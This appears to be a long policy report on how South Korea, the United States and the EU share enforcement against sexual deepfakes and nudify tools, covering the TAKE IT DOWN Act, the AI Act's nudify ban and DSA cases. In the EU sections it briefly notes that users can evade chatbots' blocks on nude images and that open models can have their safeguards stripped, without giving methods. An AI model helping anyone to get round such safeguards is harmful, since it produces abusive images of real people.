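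| Period | Videos sent for review | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3,574 | 298 |
| 2023 | 7,187 | 599 |
| 2024 | 23,109 | 1,926 |
| 2025 | 15,808 | 1,317 |
| January to August 2026 | 17,378 | 2,172 |

Both trends can be real, because the police count offences and the review body counts videos. One offender can post hundreds of videos, and a foreign site can repost old ones without any new offence coming to the police. The review totals also depend on how many people search for videos and report them. The review body could not decide cases for more than six months of 2025, so that year's dip may be a poor guide to how much abuse there was.

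The police figures give some evidence of a real fall. Undercover investigations rose by about 243% over the year, and more investigation would normally uncover more offences. Total cyber sex crimes stayed about level while deepfake cases fell, which suggests that the cause was specific to deepfakes. But that cause could be tougher deepfake penalties, the joint response or both, as they began within months of each other. The data are also imperfect, since the police give 1,168 deepfake cases for November 2025 to October 2026, slightly fewer than for the ten months within that period.

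The council's most direct claim is that there are fewer illegal sites. At the council's third meeting, on 22 September 2026, the gender equality ministry announced that the number of live sites had fallen 29%, from 6,683 to 4,736. 박 (2026), in *불법 성착취물 사이트 29% 줄었다...운영자 32명 검거·27억원 환수*, adds that police had caught 32 operators.

Illegal sites also close or move without help from a council. Of all the sites recorded since 2018, 81% were inaccessible at the first count. If the support centre had added sites and the sites had closed at steady rates, about 5% of live sites would disappear each month. Ordinary closures would then explain a fall of 5% to 20% by 22 September, depending on whether the first count took place in August or as early as May. The actual fall was larger, so the campaign probably closed some sites that would otherwise have survived.

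Fewer live addresses may not mean fewer videos, since operators often move a blocked site to a new domain. The arrests are also hard to credit to the council, because the 32 were probably among the 38 operators police caught in a crackdown that began in November 2025, six months before the joint team opened.

Better records would help to separate the council's effect from other influences. For each case, members could record who found it, who passed it to whom, what the recipient did and how long this took. An evaluator could then check whether the recipient would have found the case anyway, and compare its progress with that of cases that arrived as ordinary complaints.

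South Korea could also run an experiment. The team cannot pursue all 385 groups of sites at once, so it could choose at random which half to tackle first. If more sites in that half than in the other had closed after two months, and their videos had not reappeared elsewhere, that would be good evidence that joint action works. Urgent cases, such as a site that publishes victims' addresses, should not wait, so the team could deal with them first and leave them out of the comparison.

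### Papers and enforcement

Critics complain that councils produce papers instead of enforcement. This is largely true of the British and Australian forums' work on synthetic media, which has consisted mainly of research and plans. Such papers can help a regulator open a better case, but readers cannot tell from a forum's list of publications whether they did.

The evidence that sharing information leads to enforcement is stronger. South Korean police opened 165 investigations between March and October 2026 using leads from foreign bodies such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects platforms' reports of child abuse material. They caught 70 people as a result. These were child abuse cases in general, not only deepfakes, and the leads did not come through the domestic council. But they show that information from another organisation can produce arrests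 when the recipient has the power and staff to use it.

Many data requests fail when the recipient is not obliged to share. South Korean police sent 26,697 requests to foreign messaging services and platforms and got answers to about 58%, according to Jung (2026), in *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace*. A police team leader wants the country to join the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cooperation against cybercrime. An official of the review committee said there was "no practical way to compel" foreign sites to remove content. The committee can ask Korean internet providers to block such a site, but the original stays online. A domestic council cannot solve this problem, although a joint request from three agencies may persuade a hosting company that ignored a request from one.

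The DRCF and DP-REG could answer their critics with little effort by publishing how many cases their members refer to one another each year, and the results. For cases still under investigation, they could publish only totals to protect confidential details. If the number were close to zero, the members would need to find out whether they had nothing to refer, lacked a legal gateway, or had never asked their investigators to look for cases that belonged to another regulator.

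## Dividing responsibility between agencies: the United States

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, divides enforcement against sexual deepfakes between two federal agencies. The Justice Department handles cases against people who publish the images, and the FTC handles cases against platforms. Congress did not name a lead agency or set up a council to coordinate the response. States and some cities apply their own laws to the same events, and the Act has no rule on who should take a case first.

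### Two federal enforcers

The criminal part of the Act took effect immediately. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), it creates seven offences, with separate ones for real images and "digital forgeries" (the Act's term for intimate deepfakes), and for publishing and threatening to publish. For a deepfake of an adult, prosecutors must prove that the accused knowingly published it without the person's consent and either meant to cause harm or caused it. They must also prove that the image does not concern a matter of public interest, and that the person had not voluntarily exposed, in public or for money, what it shows.

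The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish a deepfake carries up to 18 months, or 30 months if it shows a minor. The government can also take property that an offender used to commit the crime, such as a website's domain name.

Unlike British law, the Act does not punish someone who makes a fake nude and keeps it private. It may not apply to someone who sends the image to one friend either, because Congress did not define "publish". A court could decide that the word means making something known to the public, although one federal court took a broader view when it applied a different law to Twitter's direct messages.

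The platforms' duty began a year later, on 19 May 2026. It applies to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly host what users post, and to any service that regularly publishes intimate images without consent. Email and broadband providers are exempt. National Law Review suggests the definition may extend to some gaming and cloud services. Once a platform receives a valid request, it has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. A cropped or edited copy may not count as identical, so the victim may have to report it separately.

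A platform that fails to comply faces a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, as the FTC (2026) warned companies on the day enforcement began. If a court treated each ignored request as a separate violation, a platform that ignored 1,000 of them could owe about $53 million. Meta could easily afford that, but it would probably bankrupt a small nudify company.

The wording of the Take It Down Act could weaken the FTC's position. The criminal offences mention both "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries", but the removal duty mentions only the first, so a platform could argue that it has no duty to remove deepfakes. The Congressional Research Service has a good answer to this argument, since the Act defines a forgery as a type of intimate visual depiction. The FTC also tells companies that the duty covers both real and fake images.

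The other doubt concerns Section 230 of the Communications Act, which protects websites from many claims over what their users post. The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not say whether the FTC's new power overrides that protection. Companies have used Section 230 as a defense against the FTC before, with mixed results. The FTC's duty is clear, but until a court rules on both questions, a determined company could contest its power to carry it out.

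### States and cities

Every state has a law against sharing intimate images without consent, but many of these laws do not cover images made with AI. The state laws still apply alongside the federal Act, which has no preemption clause to override them. States nevertheless wanted federal help because many platforms are based in another state or country, where a state's officials have little power to force them to remove anything (National Association of Attorneys General, *Congress’s Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, 2025).

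States and cities have gone further than Congress against nudification tools. Minnesota passed a ban on the technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it as a violation of free speech. Masnick (2026) condemns nudify apps and Grok's sexualised images but thinks xAI has a good case because the law is far too broad. San Francisco sued 16 "undressing" websites in 2024, and in July 2026 its city attorney, David Chiu, demanded that Apple and Google remove 13 nudify apps from their stores. Some state attorneys general have also opened inquiries into xAI.

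Several public enforcers can pursue a company that makes synthetic media tools, but only the FTC can enforce the TAKE IT DOWN Act's requirement that platforms remove reported intimate images within 48 hours. If the FTC does not act against a platform that ignores removal requests, a state attorney general cannot bring the same case.

### One victim's route

Suppose the woman in the fake nude lives in Ohio, which has no law specifically on deepfakes. She must first find the request form for every platform that carries the image. In each request, she or someone she authorises must identify the image well enough for the platform to find it, state in good faith that she did not consent, sign, and give contact details.

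Where she goes next depends on what she wants.

| What she wants | Where she goes | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Action against a platform that ignores her request | FTC, through TakeItDown.ftc.gov | The FTC can punish the company, but does not offer a ruling on her image |
| Punishment for the man who posted it | Local police, or the FBI through its online complaint centre | Local police have no deepfake offence to use, and the FBI may not take a small case |
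| Action against the nudify tool | FTC, her state attorney general or a city attorney | The federal Act does not ban the tool, and her own state may not either |
| Compensation | A private lawyer and the courts | The federal right to sue may cover only real images |

A mistake at any of these points delays the victim. The FTC cannot prosecute the man if she reports him there, and it is the FTC, not the FBI, that enforces the deadline if a platform will not remove the image. The Justice Department's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* lists the FBI's contacts for reporting images and the FTC's site for reporting platforms, which helps, but she still has to sort her complaint into two parts.

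Compensation is the least certain part of her route. In 2022, Congress gave victims of intimate image abuse a federal right to sue, but did not specify whether that right covers deepfakes. Some states, such as New York, allow lawsuits over both real and fake images. A bill called the DEFIANCE Act would create a clear federal right to sue over fakes. It had not passed by June 2026, when NCOSE, an American group that campaigns against sexual exploitation and pornography, urged readers to lobby for it in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026).

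#### The first conviction

An Ohio case shows how long it can take to reach the right agency. In *Fake Images and Real Victims*, Beck describes a woman in Hilliard who began to receive violent threats and sexual images of herself, some made with AI. In January 2025 she went to the local police. Two days later they questioned James Strahler, a man she had dated, and he admitted sending the messages. The police charged him with minor offences, and an order barred him from contacting her.

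Strahler resumed his harassment that spring. By then the police had searched his phone and found that he was also targeting two other women he had dated. In June, about five months after the first report, more women came forward and the police passed the case to the FBI (Cole, 2026, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). Neither Ohio nor the federal government had a specific deepfake offence when the woman first asked for help, as the TAKE IT DOWN Act became law between her report and the referral.

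Strahler pleaded guilty in April 2026, and in September a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison. He had also admitted cyberstalking and producing obscene material depicting children. The single deepfake count carried at most two years, so the other charges must account for at least 13. The case is good evidence that federal prosecutors can stop a dangerous stalker, but it is little guide to the sentence a man would get for posting one fake nude.

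### The record to December 2026

Both federal agencies have acted, but the Justice Department has gone further.

| Month in 2026 | Body | Action | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Justice Department | Strahler's guilty plea | TAKE IT DOWN Act and other criminal laws |
| May | FTC | Reminder letters to 15 large technology companies | TAKE IT DOWN Act |
| May | FTC | Warning letters to 12 nudify companies | TAKE IT DOWN Act |
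| May | Justice Department | Charges against two men in New York | TAKE IT DOWN Act |
| June | Justice Department and Homeland Security | Seizure of two deepfake domains | TAKE IT DOWN Act |
| October | FTC | Lawsuit against a company selling help to sextortion victims | Consumer protection law |

The two men charged in New York are Cornelius Shannon and Arturo Hernandez. Prosecutors allege that Shannon posted at least 360 albums of deepfakes showing about 90 women, and that Hernandez posted about 113 albums showing about 50. Most of the known victims were famous, but Hernandez allegedly also used photographs from a high school yearbook.

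Beck found only these two cases and Strahler's by July, and observes that the Act has mainly helped against the most prolific offenders. Focusing on them is a sensible use of a small number of federal prosecutors, but it means that a woman whose colleague makes one fake nude of her will probably depend on state law.

#### Seizing a website

In June a federal judge approved warrants to seize CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports that French investigators estimated the site held about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos, depicting 14,000 people.

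This case required cooperation between several countries, and it went well. Italian police told American investigators about the site, and the Americans gathered evidence and shared it with France under the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. French police arrested a man in Nice. According to the Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, this was the first domain seizure under the Act. The United States had unusual reach over the site because an American company runs the registry for all .com addresses. A domain with a different ending could be much harder to seize.

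A seizure also blocks more images at once than any request form could. But it does not delete the copies that 200,000 registered users may have saved, and search engines can keep showing traces of the site, as Google did with CFAKE.

#### Letters from the FTC

The FTC has mostly written letters and published advice. In the week before the duty began, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, reminded 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, of the deadline. The FTC (2026) then opened its complaints website. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), and it planned a December event for librarians, *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026).

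The FTC's toughest step was to write to 12 companies that offer nudify tools. In the FTC (2026) template for these letters, dated 20 May, staff say they have reason to believe that the recipient is a covered platform and has broken the Act, and ask it to contact them within 48 hours. The breach they identify is the lack of a way for victims to request removal, so a nudify company could fix it by adding a form and continue to sell fake nudes. British and Australian regulators faced a similar limit when they used age checks against such services.

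The letters also mention the FTC's general power over unfair business practices, which it used in a 2018 case over the publication of intimate images and personal information. The FTC could argue that selling fake nudes of real people is itself unfair. That would deal with the tool directly, but the FTC has not yet tested the argument in court.

As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have announced a complaint or settlement against any platform under the Act. It may have investigations under way, since it usually keeps them confidential, and six months is short for a federal case. It did act for victims in October, when it sued Digital Forensics for allegedly misleading people who had paid the company to end sextortion attacks. The FTC (2026) announced that a court had granted its request to halt the company's activities temporarily. This was a standard false advertising case,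 the kind of work the FTC knows best.

### Does a legal duty speed up removal?

The best evidence that it does comes from a test Qiwei and colleagues ran on X in 2024, before the Act existed. They posted 50 AI-made nude images and reported half as copyright infringement and half under X's own policy against non-consensual nudity. X removed all the images reported for copyright within about a day, but none of the others in more than three weeks. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) cites the test as evidence that platforms' reporting systems fail victims.

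Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a platform that ignores a copyright notice can become liable for its users' infringement, but in 2024 X faced no comparable federal penalty for ignoring a report of a fake nude. The test covered only one platform and a small number of images, and X may have used different staff or software for the two kinds of report. Still, the test shows that X could remove a nude image quickly.

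Copyright has always been a poor remedy for deepfakes because it usually belongs to whoever took the photograph. A woman can use it against a deepfake made from her selfie, but perhaps not against one made from the portrait on her employer's website. The 2026 duty gives her a legal deadline regardless of who owns the picture.

Newer studies do not yet show whether the deadline works. Fontana and colleagues cite later research by Qiwei and colleagues (2026), in which victims found platforms' reporting processes opaque, hostile and ineffective. Fontana and colleagues' own study of Grok ends in March 2026, two months before the duty began.

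Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, tested whether the Act's passage affected three websites that host sexual deepfakes. The House of Representatives passed the bill in late April 2025, and within a week the largest deepfake site, MrDeepfakes, shut down. They counted weekly posts on the three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025, and used the trend in other kinds of pornography on the same sites to estimate how much deepfake content would have been posted without these two events.

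Deepfake posting did not fall below the estimate on any site, and in several respects it rose. The researchers think users moved to these sites from MrDeepfakes. On one site the rise began before either event, and AI tools were improving in those months, so some of the growth would probably have happened anyway. The study found no sign that the sites were removing deepfakes. It is a fair test of whether passing a law deters people, and it suggests that the law's passage did not. It cannot test the removal duty or the effect of convictions, because both came later.

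The simplest way to find out whether the duty works would be to repeat the 2024 test on X and several smaller platforms, and the FTC could do this itself. If platforms still removed copyrighted images within a day but took weeks to remove fake nudes, the FTC would also have evidence for a case.

### Objections to the division

#### False notices

The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives platforms a strong reason to remove anything that someone reports, because they risk a penalty if they keep an unlawful image and are protected if they remove a lawful one in good faith. Copyright law lets the person who posted the material contest a notice and punishes some false claims, but the Act does neither. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of intimate image abuse, and the libertarian Cato Institute share this concern.

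Supporters can reply that complainants must sign their requests and give contact details, and that a wrongly removed nude can be restored but a copied one cannot be recalled. These are good reasons to remove an image first, but not to refuse an appeal afterwards. Congress could let the person who posted the image contest its removal, keeping it offline until the appeal is decided. It could also penalise people who knowingly send false requests.

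#### Free speech

Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that intimate image abuse is a serious harm but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". The objection applies mostly to the removal duty. The highest courts of six states have upheld laws against sharing intimate images, and the federal offences have limits similar to those in the state laws, including an exception for matters of public concern. The removal process has no equivalent exception, and a platform has two days to decide whether to remove an image that might be newsworthy or satirical.

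Judges may take these arguments seriously. In August 2026 a federal appeals panel held that the First Amendment protects the private possession of AI-generated sexual images of children who do not exist. Officials therefore cannot assume that every law on synthetic sexual images will survive a challenge, although the ruling does not protect publishing a deepfake of a real woman.

#### Selective enforcement

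Because the FTC alone enforces the removal duty, critics fear that it could pursue platforms the government dislikes and spare its friends. President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he planned to use the law himself. The FTC's reminder letters do not support the critics' concern, since they went to X as well as to its rivals, but letters take little effort and a lawsuit would be a better test. The FTC could answer critics by publishing the number of complaints about each platform and what it did about them.

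Letting state attorneys general also enforce the duty would protect against bias and inaction. Congress already lets states sue under the federal children's online privacy law. Because a platform might face several lawsuits over the same failure, states would have to notify the FTC and could not sue if the FTC had already done so.

#### Capacity and conflicting aims

The FTC also enforces competition, privacy and general consumer law, so sexual deepfakes could easily become what Biber calls a secondary goal. The FTC does not need a staff the size of Ofcom's for this task, because it does not write detailed codes and platforms make the removal decisions. But it will probably need to win at least one penalty case before platforms take its letters as seriously as they take eSafety's informal requests in Australia.

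One agency's enforcement can also undermine another's prosecutions. In September 2025 the FTC reached a settlement with Aylo, the owner of Pornhub, over its failure to block child sexual abuse material. Riana Pfefferkorn argues in *The Trump FTC's War On Porn* (Techdirt, 2025) that the settlement endangers criminal prosecutions. Federal law requires American platforms to report such material when they find it, but not to search for it. If the FTC orders a company to search, a defendant can argue that the company acted as a government agent and needed a warrant. A judge who agreed could exclude the images from the trial.

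Her title predicts that offenders "will walk free", which is too certain, because courts may distinguish a settlement from an order to search. Still, the agencies' mandates do conflict, since the FTC wants companies to look harder and prosecutors need the search to be voluntary. Prosecutors could reduce the risk by reviewing the terms of any FTC settlement that involves scanning users' files.

### Preemption and who may act

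Politicians in the United States have argued since 2025 about whether federal law should override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on enforcing them. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and directing officials to draft a federal law that would override many of them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so Congress or a court would have to do it.

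The effect on sexual deepfakes would depend on which state laws a federal statute overrode. State criminal laws against sharing intimate images mostly target the person who posts them, whatever technology that person used, so a federal statute aimed at AI developers might not affect those laws. Minnesota's ban on nudification technology is much more likely to be overridden, because it regulates what an AI product can do. Overriding laws of that kind would stop states from policing the making of the tools, the stage that Congress has covered least.

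The 2025 order asks that the proposed federal law leave state protections for children in place. That exception would cover a state law on sexual images of schoolgirls, but not necessarily one that protects the adult woman in Ohio. Section 230 already limits the states in a similar way, since it can block their claims against platforms over users' posts but does not apply to federal criminal law. If Congress also took away the states' power over nudify tools, no agency would have an explicit duty to deal with them unless Congress gave one to the FTC or the Justice Department.

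## Dividing responsibility between levels: the European Union

American politicians are still arguing about how far federal law should override state law. In the European Union, legislation already settles much of the division of responsibility between levels of government. National authorities oversee some companies and products, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, oversees others. Four sets of rules apply to deepfakes.

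| Law | What it covers | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Companies that supply AI systems, and organisations that use them | National market surveillance authorities; the Commission's AI Office for some systems |
| Digital Services Act (DSA) | Social networks, app stores, search engines and web hosts | National Digital Services Coordinators; the Commission for the largest services |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Use of a person's photograph, voice or other data | National data protection authorities |
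| National criminal law | People who make or share illegal images, or commit fraud | Police and prosecutors |

The AI Act treats AI systems much like toys or machines, so its main enforcers are market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check whether products on sale follow the rules. Under the DSA, each country has a Digital Services Coordinator, and a company normally answers to the coordinator in the country where it has its main EU office. For many large American platforms that country is Ireland, so the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, supervises services used across Europe. The GDPR has a similar system for cross-border cases.

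### The 2026 amendments

The original AI Act of 2024 put the AI Office in charge of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which companies use to build products. It left most of these products to national authorities. In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed moving many more of them to the AI Office. The Commission noted that countries were late in naming their authorities. It estimated that the new tasks would require the equivalent of 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom could be moved from other Commission work.

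Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, agreed on the text of the amendments on 7 May 2026. Digital Policy Alert records that Parliament passed them on 16 June by 423 votes to 57 and the Council adopted them on 29 June. They entered into force on 27 July, and the AI Office's new powers applied from 2 August.

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), only the AI Office can enforce the AI Act against the suppliers of two groups of systems:

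- **Systems built on the supplier's own model:** the same company, or the same corporate group, developed both the general-purpose model and the product. A chatbot from a company that trains its own models is the usual example.
- **Systems inside very large services:** the AI is part of a platform or search engine that the Commission has designated as very large under the DSA, which means more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. It does not matter who developed the model.

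The first group has exceptions. National authorities still supervise AI in regulated products such as medical devices, AI that helps to run critical infrastructure, AI for the courts, and certain systems that police forces, border agencies and financial institutions supply. These exceptions will rarely matter for deepfakes. More importantly, the AI Office supervises a system's users only if they belong to the same corporate group as the supplier. If an advertising agency uses an unrelated company's chatbot to make fake nudes, the agency answers to its national authority.

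A national authority that suspects a breach by a company the AI Office supervises can send the Office a reasoned request. The Office must reply within four months, saying either that it will act or why it will not. It can also open a case on its own initiative or after a complaint. It can inspect premises, demand access to a system, and impose daily penalties on a company that refuses to cooperate.

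### The ban on nudify systems

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material, including images of children who do not exist.

A supplier breaks the ban if its system is intended to make such material, as a dedicated nudify app is. It also breaks the ban if the system produces such material in a foreseeable and repeatable way, without significant technical changes, because the supplier has not installed adequate safeguards. This second test covers general chatbots and image generators, which the British offence of supplying a nudify tool may not cover. It also applies whether or not a chatbot searches the web or lets users share images, whereas Ofcom's powers depend on those features.

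The ban's effect will depend largely on which safeguards count as adequate. According to the European Parliament and Council, safeguards should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of it, even when users try to get around them in foreseeable ways. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, notes that OpenAI and Google already block requests for nude images of real people, but users can evade the blocks. A regulator will have to decide how much evasion a company must prevent. The Commission published draft guidelines the day the ban took effect and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

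The ban does not cover a realistic fake of a woman in a bikini if the image reveals no intimate parts and shows no sexual act, although such an image can still humiliate her. It also leaves out most private users, because the AI Act regulates "deployers" and its definition excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. A man who makes a fake nude image of a colleague at home will therefore usually be liable only under criminal law.

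That law varies by country. Schwarzwälder Bote's *EU verbietet ab Mittwoch KI-Systeme für sexualisierte Deepfakes* reports that Germany plans to criminalise creating such images. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women gives all member states until June 2027 to criminalise making sexual deepfakes public, but does not require them to punish someone who keeps the image private.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. Chatbot makers risk far larger fines than a nudify company with a turnover of €2 million, which could be fined at most €140,000 and may worry more about an order to leave the market.

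The amendments also deal with safety testing, which British criminal law long prevented for child abuse material. The EU ban does not apply where national law gives a defence, and the European Parliament and Council mention testing a system's safeguards as an example. Developers in a country without such a defence could still face the same conflict between testing and criminal law that British developers faced.

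### Labels under Article 50

Article 50 of the AI Act has required labels on synthetic media since 2 August 2026. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*, companies that supply generative AI must add machine-readable marks and tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, while organisations that use AI must disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest.

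Suppliers whose systems were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine for missing marks at €15 million or 3% of turnover. According to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Commission has published guidelines, and there is a voluntary code of practice on marking.

Enforcement of Article 50 follows the same split between national authorities and the AI Office. A mark helps viewers only if the platform reads it and tells them about it, which Article 50 does not require platforms to do. The DSA lists prominent labels on deepfakes among the measures that very large platforms can take to reduce risks, and the Commission enforces that law. A national authority can therefore oversee how an image generator marks its output while the Commission oversees how a platform labels it.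 As with the ban, the duty to disclose a deepfake does not apply to someone acting privately.

### Four cases

Suppose the woman in the fake nude lives in Germany. The Bundesnetzagentur is Germany's market surveillance authority for most AI systems. It also regulates telecoms, post and energy networks and houses the country's Digital Services Coordinator. The table shows who could act against the companies involved.

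| Case | Supplier of the tool (AI Act) | Service that carries it (DSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Small nudify app on its own website | Bundesnetzagentur | Coordinator for the web host |
| Image generator inside a large social network | AI Office | Commission |
| Open model with its safeguards removed | Bundesnetzagentur | Coordinator for the site that hosts the files |
| Nudify app in Apple's or Google's app store | Bundesnetzagentur | Commission |

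#### A small nudify app

Most small nudify companies build on a model that someone else developed, so they fall outside the AI Office's exclusive powers. EU product law lets market surveillance authorities such as Germany's Bundesnetzagentur buy access to an app under a cover identity to test it. If the app breaks the ban, the agency can order the company to fix or withdraw it within 15 working days at most. If the company ignores the order, the agency can prohibit the app in Germany and notify the Commission and the other member states. Unless one of them objects within 30 days, the other countries must restrict the app too.

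One active national authority can therefore protect people in other countries. Enforcement is harder when the operator hides behind a false name or has no assets in the EU. As a last resort against a serious risk, the authority can require internet companies to restrict access to the site, but the operator can open another site.

#### An image generator inside a social network

Here the AI Office is the only enforcer of the AI Act, even if the network bought the generator from another company. The Commission staff who enforce the DSA normally look at the case first, because the DSA already requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their features. The Commission's case over Grok on X is an example. A data protection authority, often the Irish one, can examine how the company used people's photographs.

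Two teams inside the Commission may find it hard to share evidence, because the amendments allow officials to use information gathered under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If the company refuses, the Commission could have to request the same records twice.

The AI Office would also be responsible for a standalone chatbot from the same company if the company developed the model. This avoids the gap that Ofcom faced over the standalone version of Grok.

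#### An open model without its safeguards

Anyone can download an open model, run it on their own computer and change it. Köver explains that if someone deliberately modifies such a model, for example by removing its protections, the result counts as a new system for which that person is liable. If they offer it to the public in Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur can act against them.

The ban can still apply to the original developer if the model produces intimate images without "significant technical modification". A developer whose filter anyone can switch off in a minute therefore has a much weaker defence than one whose safeguards take skill and computing power to remove. The European Parliament and Council accept that reasonable measures may differ for open releases. AlgorithmWatch, a German civil society group, warned that making developers liable for every misuse would stifle research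 and favour the largest companies.

Once the modified file is on many computers, AI Act authorities can do little about private use. The police would have to find each user, and would need an offence that covers what the user did.

#### A nudify app in an app store

Two regulators now have a role in dealing with the same app: the Bundesnetzagentur can act against its maker, and the Commission supervises how Apple's and Google's stores deal with the risk of illegal apps, because both stores are very large platforms under the DSA. The Commission can ask why a store accepted a whole category of such apps, whereas the German agency would normally deal with them one at a time.

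Victims do not have to wait for either, because anyone can report an illegal app to the store, which must consider the report. If the store removes the app, new downloads stop sooner than they would through any investigation, though the company may still offer the service through its website.

### When the Commission takes over a DSA case

Only the Commission can enforce the extra duties of very large platforms, such as assessing and reducing the risks their services create. Both the Commission and the coordinator in a platform's home country can enforce the duties that very large platforms share with smaller services, such as handling reports of illegal content. To prevent parallel cases, the DSA suspends one authority's power over a case once another authority has taken it up.

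Under Article 66 of the DSA, the Commission notifies all national coordinators when it opens formal proceedings. The coordinators must send the Commission any information they hold about the suspected breach, and the home coordinator loses its power to pursue that breach.

Suppose a woman in Austria reports a fake nude to a social network with its EU office in Dublin, and the network ignores her. She can complain to the Austrian coordinator, which can pass the complaint to the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The Irish regulator can investigate whether the network's reporting system meets the DSA's standards. It has to stop if the Commission opens a case about that system, but can continue if the Commission's case concerns only scam adverts. How the Commission words its opening decision therefore determines how much the national regulator can still do.

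The rule suspends only powers under the DSA. Police can still investigate the man who posted the image, the data protection authority can still act under the GDPR, and an Austrian court can still order the network to remove the image. If the rule stopped all of them, the victim would be left without help while the Commission examined the company's systems.

Companies benefit because two regulators cannot demand different changes to the same reporting system. But the arrangement loses the insurance that Landau saw in overlapping agencies, because the DSA sets no deadline for the Commission to finish a case and the national regulator cannot step in if the Commission moves slowly. Coordinators may also hesitate to spend money on an investigation that the Commission could take over, although nobody appears to have measured whether this happens.

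The AI Act is stricter because national authorities have no power of their own over systems in the AI Office's two groups, even if the Office never opens a case. Their only protection is the right to a reasoned answer within four months.

### The first enforcement

On the day the nudify ban began, the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* announced requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. The Commission asked whether nudify apps are available or spreading on their services, and what the companies have done to stop this. A request for information does not open formal proceedings, so it does not trigger the stand-down rule.

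Officials made these requests under the DSA rather than the new ban. They could write to three companies they already supervise, but finding the makers of many small apps will take longer. The AI Office's online complaint tool covers only systems within its remit. People can also take a breach of the ban directly to court.

Peters (2026) reported in *Perversapps* on 4 December, two days into the ban, that nine of the ten most popular nudify sites were still reachable. That is too soon to judge the ban, since even a quick national order gives the company time to respond. Repeating the count in the spring would be a much better test.

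#### The finding against Meta

On 3 December, the Commission turned to scam adverts, another source of deepfake harm. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes millions of scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram, which people in the EU saw billions of times. Some used AI-generated or altered images of public figures who seemed to have made money from an investment.

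The Commission's preliminary view is that Meta did not properly assess this risk, although the risk had hardly changed over the company's first four annual risk reports. It also thinks Meta failed to detect fake accounts that posted adverts in bulk, and gave users poor tools for reporting them. It suggests that Meta verify advertisers and warn banks about suspicious content before people lose money. Meta can reply, and if the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

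The case shows that a general duty to reduce risk can cover scam adverts without a special code, while Ofcom's code on the same problem may not be final until mid-2027. But the case has been slow. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach a finding that is still provisional, and Meta could continue to carry such adverts in the meantime. The evidence included complaints passed on by the Irish, Czech and Austrian coordinators, which suggests that national complaints can contribute to a central case.

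#### National readiness

Enforcing the ban on small nudify apps depends on national authorities, and some countries missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming them. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced in July 2026, almost a year after that deadline, that it was taking up its central role under Germany's new AI law. Köver reports that it received more than 40 new posts for the work. It had about four months to prepare for the ban.

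Green members of the European Parliament said a week before the ban began that Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had no authority to enforce it (Grüne, 2026). They had organised a letter in which 81 MEPs from the Green, left, liberal and social democratic groups asked the Commission to look for illegal apps itself, without waiting for complaints, and to take legal action against the three countries. The MEPs also want the Commission to extend its proceedings against Meta to adverts for nudify apps.

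The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports Belgium's explanation for not yet having an authority in place. The government is dividing the work among several sector regulators, with the telecoms regulator BIPT likely to play the main part, and each needs a formal legal appointment. The Belgian parliament has not set a date to vote on the appointments. Until it approves them, the ban is in force in Belgium, but no Belgian market surveillance authority can apply it to a small nudify app. The AI Office can still act there against a large chatbot, so the enforcement gap is widest for the companies that most clearly break the law.

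### Expertise and distance from victims

Central enforcement has clear advantages against large companies. A platform that serves the whole EU needs one answer, rather than 27, about whether its safeguards are adequate. The Commission can combine complaints from several countries, as it did against Meta, and hire specialists that a small member state could not afford. The European Parliament and Council require the Commission to give the AI Office adequate resources.

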